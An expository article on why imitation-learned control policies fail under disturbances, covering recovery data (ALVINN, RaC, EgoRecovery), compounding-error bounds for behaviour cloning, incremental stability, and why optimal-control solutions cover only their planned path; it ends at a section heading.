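# Robustness of learned control policies to disturbances, and the role of recovery data

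## Learned controllers, disturbances and recovery data

A learned controller is a rule for operating a machine that engineers obtain by training on examples, whereas older controllers follow equations worked out by hand. Learned controllers steer vehicles, fly drones and move robot arms, and they are usually neural networks. Many are trained by imitation. A person or a planning program does the task well, a computer records it, and training adjusts the network until its commands match the recorded ones. The resulting controller often works while the machine stays close to the recorded situations, but fails when a gust, a push or a slippery floor moves it away from them. The most direct remedy is recovery data, meaning examples of correct action in those other situations. This data is hard to collect because a skilled person or program seldom gets into them.

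Take a drone that has to fly along a straight path. Its state, x, is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, velocity and tilt. Its action, u, is the command to the motors. The dynamics, f, give the next state from the present state and action. Since no real drone follows its model exactly, the equation needs one more term:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

Here t is the time step, and the disturbance w(t) is whatever the model left out of that step. If w is zero and f is exact, the drone flies its nominal trajectory. A policy π is a rule that turns the observed state into an action. Because it uses the current state at every step, it is a form of closed-loop control. A list of motor commands fixed before take-off would be open-loop control, since the drone would follow it to the end regardless of where it was.

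The expert is the person, planner or controller whose actions the policy should copy, and a demonstration is one recorded run of states with the expert's action in each. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to a set of demonstrations by minimising the average gap between the policy's action π(x) and the expert's action u. This is ordinary supervised learning, which guarantees small errors on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples.

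Control breaks that condition. A drone's wrong command affects where the drone will be a moment later, whereas mislabelling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) distinguish two average errors. Behaviour cloning minimises the policy's average error over the states the expert visits, but success in flight depends on its average error over the states the policy itself visits. The difference between these two sets of states is called distribution shift.

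A perfect demonstration does not determine how a learned policy will respond to a disturbance. Suppose the state is only the drone's sideways offset p from the path, in metres, and its sideways speed v, and the action u is a sideways acceleration. A faultless pilot keeps all three at zero throughout. The rule "u = 0, always" fits that recording with no error, and so does u = −p − 2v, which pushes the drone back whenever it is off the path. More faultless flights would not distinguish the two, but the rules respond differently to a gust. If a gust gives the drone a sideways speed of half a metre per second, the first rule leaves it five metres off course after ten seconds, ignoring air drag. Under the second rule, it strays about 18 centimetres and then returns to the path.

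### Three sources of deviation

The gust is an outside force, which is the most familiar reason for a machine to leave its path. A shove from a passer-by and a knock against a door frame are also outside forces, and all three enter the equation through w.

Changes in dynamics are a less obvious kind of disturbance. A drone that picks up a parcel accelerates less for the same thrust, a worn motor pulls to one side, and a floor turns slippery after rain. The machine's motion now follows a different function f′ instead of the f that held during the demonstrations, even though nothing external has pushed it.

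The policy's own prediction errors are the remaining source, and they occur even in still air with a brand-new drone. No network reproduces its expert exactly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, isolate this case: their dynamics have no w at all, and only the starting state is random. The imitator's mistakes are then the only thing that can separate it from the expert, and in some systems the separation still grows exponentially with the length of the task. (Their theorems accordingly leave wind, payload and wear aside.)

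One line of algebra puts the three together. Write π* for the expert's policy and π for the learned one. The machine's actual next state is f′(x, π(x)) + w, and adding and subtracting the same terms turns this into

x(t+1) = f(x, π*(x)) + w + [f′(x, π(x)) − f(x, π(x))] + [f(x, π(x)) − f(x, π*(x))]

The first term is the state the expert would have reached on the original machine. The remaining terms together give the deviation from that state, caused by the outside force, the change in the dynamics and the policy's error. Whichever of these is largest, the next state is one the expert did not visit. If the demonstrations contain no similar states, training has not constrained the policy's next action, which may well add a further deviation.

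The sources do require different remedies. A gust or a policy error leaves the machine's dynamics unchanged, so the expert's usual action in the new state is the right one to learn. Changed dynamics can make the old action wrong even in states that the demonstrations cover. Suppose a worn motor accelerates the drone sideways by a constant 0.3 metres per second squared. The good rule from the example above, u = −p − 2v, then balances this acceleration only when p is 0.3, so the drone settles into steady flight 30 centimetres off its path. Recovery examples recorded before the wear would keep the drone from drifting further but would not remove the offset.

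The better the pilot, the closer the demonstrations stay to the nominal trajectory, so expert data contains few of the states a learned policy must recover from. Zhang and colleagues point out that undisturbed expert runs may not show the directions in which an imitator's errors grow.

### Recovery data is more than extra data

Recovery data, in the broad sense, consists of training examples that pair a state off the nominal trajectory with an action that leads back towards it or on to the goal. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides these examples into recovery segments, which return the robot to states that the demonstrations pass through earlier in the task, and correction segments, which take it forward to later ones. A drone that has missed a gate could back up and line up again (recovery) or swing round through the gate from where it is (correction).

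Large collections of ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and a correction in 16.58%.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether recording more clean runs could make up for this. They used real robots on four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush into a cup. They started each policy 20 times per task from the normal position and 20 times from a staged failure.

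| Training data per task | Success from normal start | Success from failure start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| the same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |

This is the best direct evidence that clean demonstrations and recovery data serve different purposes, though the comparison has a flaw. The 300 extra successes showed human hands, and human motion transfers poorly to a gripper. Even 300 human recoveries, with none from the robot, brought success from failure starts to only 8.8%. The use of human hands may therefore partly explain the second zero. Still, the human successes improved ordinary runs but not runs that started from failures. When combined with the 50 robot recoveries, they did help with recovery, raising success from failure starts to 65%, presumably because a robot that has recovered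 must still finish the task. The staged failures in the test resembled those in the training data, so the figures measure recovery from familiar kinds of failure.

Hu and colleagues also report needing much less data. Five hours of mixed demonstrations, recoveries and corrections gave 78.3% success at hanging a shirt, while an earlier project needed about 89 hours of expert demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different robots and networks. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues report that the mixed data was at least twice as data-efficient as clean demonstrations.

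### ALVINN and the shifted images

The problem is about as old as driving with neural networks. In *Teaching Artificial Neural Systems to Drive* (1987), Shepanski and Macy had a human trainer teach a network to drive a simulated car, including how to return to the highway after straying off it. The first clear case on a real road is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University.

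In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau used 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, with the road in many positions and orientations, to train the first version of a network that steered a van. The correct answer for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead, so every off-centre scene was a recovery example. Pomerleau predicted that if a human driver's data replaced the drawings, the network would need to learn how to return to the centre after a mistake, and accurate driving alone would not teach it that.

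The next version nevertheless dropped the drawings, because they took about six hours of computing to produce and a network trained on drawn roads that curved too gently went wrong on a sharp real bend. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes this version. A person drove while the network trained on the live camera picture, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, with the driver's steering as the correct answer. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the data contained no view from anywhere else and no example of steering back.

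In his thesis *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) considered having the driver swerve to provide examples of recovery, but rejected the idea. Unless someone switched learning off at the right moments, the network would learn to swerve away from the centre as well as return to it. The driver would also have to swerve in many settings, some of them in traffic.

Pomerleau made the missing examples in software instead. From each camera picture, the program produced 14 more, seven shifted left and seven right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 metres from its real position. The amounts differ between accounts. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees, while the thesis describes shifts of up to 0.6 metres. The program treated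 the ground as flat, calculated which patch of ground each pixel of the new picture should show, and copied the pixel that showed that patch in the original.

Some patches lay outside the original picture, so the program had to fill them in. An early method smeared the edge of the picture sideways. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, and so did the correct steering. The network therefore learned to steer by the smear, a cue that the synthetic data had introduced and that does not exist on a real road. Pomerleau then extended the edge along the direction of travel, parallel to the lane markings, and steering error on 100 real test pictures fell by 37%.

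Each shifted picture also needed a new steering answer, since the driver's own command was right only for the driver's position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point at the centre of the road some distance l ahead, and computed the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point. If the van, going straight, would miss that point sideways by d, the radius of the arc is

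r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

On a straight road, with the van half a metre off centre and l at 20 metres, this gives a gentle arc with a radius of about 400 metres. He set l to the distance the van would cover in two to three seconds, and found that the resulting arcs agreed fairly well with measurements of how people steer back.

The 15 pictures, one real and 14 shifted, replaced 15 of the 200 in a buffer of training examples, and the cycle repeated. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, Pomerleau's network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

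It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the recovery examples than the usual account suggests. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) describes ALVINN as a car that drifted to the side of the road because nobody had collected data there. Pomerleau's own road test compared three networks over 100 metres of bicycle path, after equal numbers of training pictures. The network trained without shifted pictures soon drove off the right-hand side. A second, trained with them, completed the course, averaging 28.9 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. A third, which also had the buffer, averaged 2.7 centimetres with a standard deviation of 14.8. But Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on over-learning the long right turn at the end of the training road. Because the shifted pictures added variety as well as recovery examples, the test cannot separate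 the effects of the two.

ALVINN's recovery data was easy to produce because both the new view and the new steering angle could be calculated from the geometry of a flat road. Few machines allow this, but engineers have found several other methods. Given a good model, a computer can calculate corrective actions for states around a planned path. Laskey and colleagues add small random errors to a person's commands during a demonstration, so that the person has to correct them. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues run the partly trained policy and ask the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, while Hu and colleagues have an operator take over when failure looks close. Other methods are closer to Pomerleau's approach because they generate examples from existing recordings. *PGDG* (2026) describes recovery trajectories that pass a physics check, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026)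 describes a procedure that perturbs a recorded state and generates a smooth motion back to the expert's trajectory. Simulators can also produce deviations directly by applying random forces and varying the friction while the policy trains.

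## How a small disturbance grows into a failure

A machine whose state is a single number is enough to show how a small push becomes a failure. Suppose its deviation x from the path follows

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

With no control, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which leaves 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step.

An undisturbed demonstration contains only the pair x = 0, u = 0. Like the faultless drone flight, it fits every rule of the form u = −kx, where the gain k sets how strongly the action responds to a deviation. If training happens to produce k = 0 and a gust moves the machine to x = 0.01, the deviation grows to 0.01 × 1.2²⁰, or about 0.38, after 20 steps. Under the expert, it would have shrunk to about 10⁻⁸.

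If the gust is ten times weaker, the system reaches the same deviation only about 13 steps later. The effects of a steady error can also build up. If every action is wrong by a small constant e, the deviation stays below 2e indefinitely with the expert's gain, but reaches about 187e after 20 steps with a gain of zero.

One correct example off the path removes the ambiguity. The pair x = 0.01, u = −0.007 fits only k = 0.7. This works because the rule has a single unknown and the example is accurate. Deviations shrink for any gain between 0.2 and 2.2, so there is some room for error, but if the recorded action is more than 0.005 too weak, the fitted gain falls below 0.2 and deviations grow again. An example at x = 0.1 would tolerate an error ten times as large. (On a real machine the right response is seldom a straight line, so examples far from the path may be a poor guide to the response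 close to it.)

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a general limit on how much such errors can increase the total cost of a task. They assume that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and count any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. Let ε be the learner's average probability of a mistake over the states the expert visits, T the horizon, and J(π) the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps.

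Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce the proof, which is short. Until its first mistake, the learner acts exactly like the expert, so it visits the same states and pays the same costs. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most the sum of its mistake probabilities up to that step, which cannot exceed Tε. After a mistake the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Tε, and adding up T steps gives

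J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With a horizon T of 100 steps and an error rate ε of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes per run in ordinary supervised learning would be 0.1, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Since no run can cost more than T, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. A drone that receives 50 commands a second for a minute has a horizon of 3,000, so its policy would have to differ from the expert on fewer than one command in 3,000 for the bound to be informative.

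The bound makes no assumption about the machine, and some tasks do come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next. A wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For the same 100 steps and one-in-a-thousand error rate, this comes to about 4.7. While ε is small, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it.

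The quadratic bound depends on the assumption that a mistake is never corrected. Ross and colleagues replace this assumption with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε on the states it visits itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. The proof compares runs in which the expert takes over one step later each time, and each extra step under the learner adds at most u times the probability of a mistake. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be undone, such as going over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

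In the scalar example, the expert recovers from any deviation, but this alone does not help the learner because its training data contain no recoveries. The smaller bound requires a low error rate on the states the learner itself visits, so DAgger collects the expert's corrections in those states.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake continues to have effects, which may be much shorter than the whole task. He also describes a case with severe effects, in which a simple linear rule learned to steer a car in a video game. The car failed three or four times per lap, and more demonstrations did not solve the problem. Overfitting was not the cause, because the rule's error on new pictures was close to its error on the training pictures.

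### When the length of the task stops mattering

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that part of the gap between behaviour cloning and methods that consult the expert during training came from the choice of training loss and from the way earlier proofs counted errors. For some years, researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning was inherently worse.

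They train the policy with log-loss. For every recorded step, the penalty is log(1/π(u|x)), where π(u|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Adding these penalties over a run gives the log-loss of the run as a whole, so training fits the probability of complete runs. For an expert with one fixed action in each state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

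8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest total reward possible in a run. The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for finishing the task, 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall to about 0.1, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand. If the reward is up to 1 at every step, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T².

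Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run, whereas earlier analyses bounded the average error per step and multiplied it by the number of steps, T. Their proof also avoids switching from the expert's states to the learner's, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control.

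The prediction was tested on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to remove the effect of run length, the walker's shortfall did not depend on the horizon, and longer runs did slightly better in the Atari game.

These guarantees require that the candidate policies include the expert's and that the policy use the same parameters at every time step, as most neural policies do. The quadratic growth returns when there is a separate policy for each step and rewards occur at every step. It can also return when the expert's actions are random, since the learner may then need on the order of T² demonstrations.

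*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already included the condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy. It sorts imitation problems into three regimes by whether that condition holds and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
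|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls towards zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

In the Goldilocks regime, C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. Spencer and colleagues argue that many real problems belong here. They propose combining the recorded demonstrations with a simulator that shows where the learner goes, so that training can correct for the difference between the learner's states and the expert's. This reduces the total error to order Tε without querying the expert again. In the hard regime, the learner reaches some states that no recorded example covers, and they conclude that the learner has to query the expert again.

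A small error rate can hide a large failure, as in the case of a car approaching a yellow light. In human driving, the previous action predicts the present one almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A network that receives its previous action as an input therefore learns to repeat it. Its average error is tiny, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

Spencer and colleagues also found that the standard simulated benchmarks of the time fell in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. This may explain why some experiments show little compounding error. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the learner could not see the full state that its expert used, and the performance of behaviour cloning depended more strongly on the horizon than that of DAgger. Cloning was competitive on a simulated walker but fell behind on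 a humanoid and a dog. Foster and colleagues saw little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks when the learner could represent its expert. The comparison suggests that a learner's inability to represent its expert matters more than a shortage of data.

### Why continuous actions are different

Both the quadratic bound and the log-loss guarantee treat an action as either right or wrong. That suits a program choosing among chess moves, but a drone's thrust is a continuous quantity, and a command of 0.7001 instead of 0.7 counts as a mistake even though it hardly matters. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise. Suppose the learner has to estimate a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, from n exact samples. It can get the average error down to about 1/n, yet the worst-case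 probability of not matching the function exactly remains 1. With ε = 1, the quadratic bound is empty, and log-loss fails for the same reason. (The missing guarantee does not imply that the policy fails. The walker in the experiment by Foster and colleagues had continuous actions.)

Continuous control needs a measure of how far a small error spreads, which control theory supplies in the form of incremental stability. Take two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all such pairs,

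‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where k runs from 1 to t. The first term is what remains of the difference in starting states. The sum contains the effect of every difference in actions, and old differences count for less than recent ones. If the starting states agree and the actions never differ by more than e, the states stay within Ce/(1 − ρ) of each other however long the run lasts.

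The definition applies to a machine on its own (open loop) or together with a policy (closed loop). In the closed loop, u is whatever someone adds to the policy's action. In the scalar example, the closed loop with the expert is stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, while the open loop is unstable because 1.2 is greater than 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the closed loop with the *learned* policy is incrementally stable, the extra cost is at most a constant times the training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. But the engineer usually knows only that the *expert's* loop is stable. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the learner's errors act as added inputs to the expert's loop, and these inputs may themselves grow exponentially. For example, the learner with gain zero differs from the expert by 0.7x, and this difference grows as fast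 as x does.

One might still hope that compounding would disappear if the machine were stable even without control. Many robot arms come close to this, because a fast low-level controller tracks whatever position the policy commands. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that defeat this hope. In these tasks the machine is incrementally stable both on its own and with the expert, and the expert is deterministic and smooth. A learner can reach a training error of order ε_n from n demonstrations, yet for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy without memory, at least one of the tasks has an execution error of at least a constant times

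min{1.05ᵀ ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. Over 200 steps the factor 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000. Adding noise of the same kind in every state does not help, and the result holds for any training method that uses only the recorded demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

Collecting more of the same demonstrations is an inefficient way to counter error growth. In these tasks, the training error ε_n falls as n^(−s/k), where n is the amount of data, k is the dimension of the function to be learned and s is its smoothness. With k = 4 and s = 2, quadrupling the data halves the training error, which offsets the error growth from only about 14 more steps.

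### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce the same demonstrations but need different responses to a disturbance. The version below sets the construction's one free parameter to 0.4. The state has two components, p and q, and the action has two, u₁ and u₂.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁ | −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁ |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂ | 0.2q + u₂ |
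| Expert's u₁ | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.6p | 0 |

Both systems return to rest without any control. Each system's own expert brings p to 0 in one step and reduces q to a fifth of its previous value. Near the rest point, every demonstration has p = 0, where both experts choose u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0. The learner therefore cannot tell from the data which system it is controlling.

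A smooth policy is almost linear near the rest point, so a learner that copies the expert must use u₁ = ap − 0.6q there, for some number a that the data do not determine. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. In that system, a small error in p grows at least about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

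Copying an expert can destabilize a machine that settles by itself. In system 1, a positive p lowers q, and the lower q then pulls p back. The −0.6q term in the expert's action cancels this pull, which is safe for the expert because it also controls p directly. A learner that copies the cancellation but ignores p (a = 0) removes the machine's own correction without replacing it, so p grows by 40% at every step.

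The argument also requires a nonzero p, and the dynamics contain no disturbance to produce one. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in another region, where the correct action is a curved function that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly. From there, the expert goes straight to the rest point, but the learner misses it by about ε_n along p, the direction for which it has no data.

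The learner could avoid the growth by not copying the expert's response to q, but then it makes a direct error of at least order 1/(ML²), the other term in the bound. An engineer who knew the machine's dynamics could reject every policy that makes the machine unstable, so the impossibility result applies to learners that have demonstrations but no model of the dynamics.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary networks on this construction, execution error rose during training even as error on held-out expert data fell. Random commands did better than all the learned policies, because the machine settles by itself.

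### Policies that escape, and why instability closes the way out

The proof assumes that the policy is smooth, has no memory or clock, and adds only noise whose distribution is the same in every state. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the construction can fail. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a scalar system in which the learner does not know the sign of the dynamics. With a growth factor of 1.2, for example, the system is x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t). No rule u = kx stabilizes it for both signs. But a policy that alternates between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps, although a wrong first guess temporarily multiplies the deviation by 2.4.

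A policy with memory can do better by inferring the sign from the result of one step and cancelling the motion from then on. Choosing between the two actions by coin flip also succeeds with probability approaching 1, though the deviation becomes very large in rare long runs of unlucky flips. A deterministic policy without memory can still work if it is not smooth, by switching between the two responses as the deviation moves from one narrow band of sizes to the next.

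These policies are artificial, but some practical ones share their features. A policy that commits to an action chunk uses an older state for most of its actions, so it does not fit the proof's assumptions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) similarly finds that the error of a memoryless policy can grow as 2ᵀ, and proves that predicting the expert's actions from past states slows the growth. Diffusion policies produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and their randomness depends on the state. On the hard construction they did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks improved them further. However, randomness only partly solves the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with added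 data than the training error does.

If the machine may be unstable on its own, no choice of policy can rule out exponentially growing error when the learner has only demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks where the expert stabilises the machine, but every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations has an error of at least a constant times min{2ᵀ ε_n, 1}. This bound applies even to policies with memory, arbitrary randomness and sudden jumps. Committing to a chunk of actions cannot help either, because an unstable machine drifts further away while the policy acts without new observations.

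The result holds only if the number of state dimensions is large enough, roughly in proportion to log T, where T is the horizon. With d dimensions, the theorem covers horizons up to ½e^(d/8), or about 11,000 steps when d is 80. In one dimension, a learner can try both signs, or measure the growth factor and cancel it, so a policy with memory could succeed even in the scalar example at the start of this section. In many dimensions, the machine can be unstable in far more ways, presumably too many to test before the error has grown large, in which case the demonstrations themselves have to change.

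These theorems all describe worst cases, which a real robot may not resemble, so measurements on trained policies are useful. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracks errors in a policy that uses chunks, starting from many individual states. The error clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common among the states with a clear result. Replanning at every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the error shrink reliably. The rates also depended on the length of the measurement, because an error that grows quickly at first levels off later. These measurements fit the view that imitation alone does not reliably produce recovery, but they do not show that real errors grow exponentially over a whole task.

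Errors can also grow exponentially because of the physics of the system being controlled. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies how to steady a plasma, a gas of charged particles, with an electric field. Errors grow exponentially when the policy is cloned only from the expert's trajectory. If the policy has a small error on the states it reaches itself, growth is guaranteed to be polynomial over a horizon that lengthens as the training error falls.

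### Demonstrations that cover a neighbourhood

Plain behaviour cloning does work, even on unstable machines, if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a smooth expert whose closed loop is incrementally stable. At every step after the first, the expert's states must fill a region of the state space without abrupt changes in density, and they must rarely lie near its edge or outside it. If the learned policy is also smooth and its training error is small enough, its execution error is at most

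constant × T × C²/(1 − ρ)² × (training error + √η)

where η is the probability that a state lies near the edge of the region or beyond it, and the constant depends on the dimension and smoothness of the problem. The horizon now enters only as a factor of T.

Spread-out data helps because it constrains the slope of the policy as well as its value. Two smooth functions that nearly agree throughout a region must have nearly the same slope there, and near the path the slope is the gain. In the pair of systems above, the learner could tell from demonstrations with p slightly above and below zero whether the expert applies −1.4p or 0.9p.

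Varied starting positions do not spread the data enough, because a stabilising expert soon brings the runs together. The expert in the scalar example halves the deviation at each step, so runs that start up to 10 centimetres apart are within a tenth of a millimetre of each other after ten steps. Keeping the data spread out requires disturbing the machine throughout the demonstration, for example by adding random noise to the expert's commands.

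## Why an optimal-control solution covers only its planned path

Optimal control can provide expert demonstrations without a human pilot. It is the branch of mathematics that finds the actions with the lowest total cost, which might combine fuel, time and distance from a target. A computer can solve many such problems and record the solutions. But most solvers return the best actions only along one path from one starting state, so their solutions, like a faultless human flight, don't show how to recover after a disturbance pushes the system off that path.

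Optimal solutions, like other controllers, can be open-loop or closed-loop. In *An Introduction to Optimal Control and Recent Solution Strategies*, Grüne (2025) writes a closed-loop solution as a function F(t, x) that gives an action for every time and state.

### Pontryagin and Bellman

The two kinds of solution go back to two theories of the 1950s. Lev Pontryagin's principle works along a single path. It introduces a co-state λ, with one component for each number in the state, which measures how much the remaining cost would rise if that number were slightly larger. If ℓ(x, u) is the cost per unit of time and f(x, u) is now the rate at which the state changes, the Hamiltonian is

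H = ℓ(x, u) + λ·f(x, u)

On an optimal path, the action minimises H at every moment, and the co-state changes at the rate −∂H/∂x. Finding such a path is difficult because the state is known at the start, while the conditions on the co-state apply at the end. A common method, called shooting, is to guess the starting co-state, simulate forwards, and correct the guess according to how far the result is from the required end conditions. *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks* (Izzo and Öztürk, 2020) solves for only eight unknowns for a spacecraft flying from Earth to the orbit of Venus: seven starting co-states and the flight time. A different departure state still requires a new search.

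Richard Bellman's approach works with the value function V(t, x), the lowest cost still to come from state x at time t. In continuous time it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation,

−∂V/∂t = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + ∇V·f(x, u)]

where ∇V is the slope of V with respect to the state. The u that achieves the minimum is the best action in state x, so a single solution covers every state, however the machine got there.

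But V has to be found over the whole state space. In *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, Gul Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) solved a problem whose state is a single number, using a grid of 200 points at each time step. A drone's state has 12 numbers, and 200 points for each would require a grid of 200¹², or about 4 × 10²⁷, points per time step. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A neural network can replace the grid, but it needs training data from the states it is supposed to cover.

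On the optimal path, the co-state in Pontryagin's maximum principle equals ∇V, the gradient of the value function in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. Diehl's *Pontryagins Maximum Principle in a Nutshell* derives the principle from the HJB equation for a fixed starting state. Pontryagin's conditions take little computation to solve because they involve ∇V along that path and leave out V at all other states.

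This is also why solvers and textbook derivations assume that the machine reaches each planned state. They impose the dynamics as an exact equation, with no w. Once the start and the actions are fixed, the state at step 30 can have only one value, so the solver needs only one action for it. With a random w, the machine could be in almost any state near the planned one at step 30, and no single action suits all of those states. The solver would have to find a rule at every step that gives an action for each possible state, and Gul Mohamed and colleagues point out that nobody has a tractable way to write down such rules for nonlinear machines in general.

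Spacecraft engineers have mostly accepted this limitation. According to *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023), they usually compute the optimal path on the ground and upload it, and a separate controller on board steers the spacecraft back whenever it deviates. Izzo and colleagues call this suboptimal because the best route from the new state may not lead back to the old path.

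### A push in one dimension

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, give a problem small enough to solve both ways by hand. The state x is a position and the action u is a velocity, so dx/dt = u. The cost of a run from time 0 to time T is

(1/T)∫u² dt + x(T)²

which penalises fast movement and a final position away from zero.

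Here the Hamiltonian is u²/T + λu. It does not contain x, so λ is constant, and therefore so is the best velocity. The end condition λ = 2x(T) fixes its value. From a starting position x(0), the open-loop solution is

u = −T·x(0) / (T² + 1)

The HJB equation has the solution V(t, x) = x² / (T(T − t) + 1), and the closed-loop solution that follows from it is

u = −T·x / (T(T − t) + 1)

With T = 10 and x(0) = 1, the open-loop velocity is −10/101, or about −0.099, throughout. On the undisturbed path, the feedback law gives the same velocity at every moment because x shrinks in proportion to the law's denominator. At t = 5, x is 51/101 and the denominator is 51. A recording of the run would therefore look the same with either solution.

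Suppose a push moves x up by 0.5 at t = 5, from 0.505 to 1.005. The open-loop plan continues at a velocity of −0.099 and ends half a unit too high. The feedback law doubles the velocity to about −0.197.

| Strategy | Final position | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Either solution, no push | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Open-loop plan, with push | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Return to the old path within one unit of time, then follow it | 0.010 | 0.045 |
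| Feedback law, with push | 0.020 | 0.025 |

Izzo and colleagues object to returning to the old path, and the third row shows why. Returning reaches the better final position, but hurrying back loses more than that position gains. The feedback law never rejoins the old path.

The law also responds more strongly to a deviation late in the run, when little time is left to correct it. Its gain is about 0.1 at the start and 10 at the end. A network that learned the early gain and applied it throughout would barely react to a push near the end.

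Another open-loop solution contains the missing action. The optimal path that starts at x(0) = 1.99 passes through 1.005 at t = 5, at a velocity of −0.197. A large enough collection of optimal paths from different starting states therefore contains the whole feedback law, at least when each state and time has a single best action.

### When ignoring the noise does no harm

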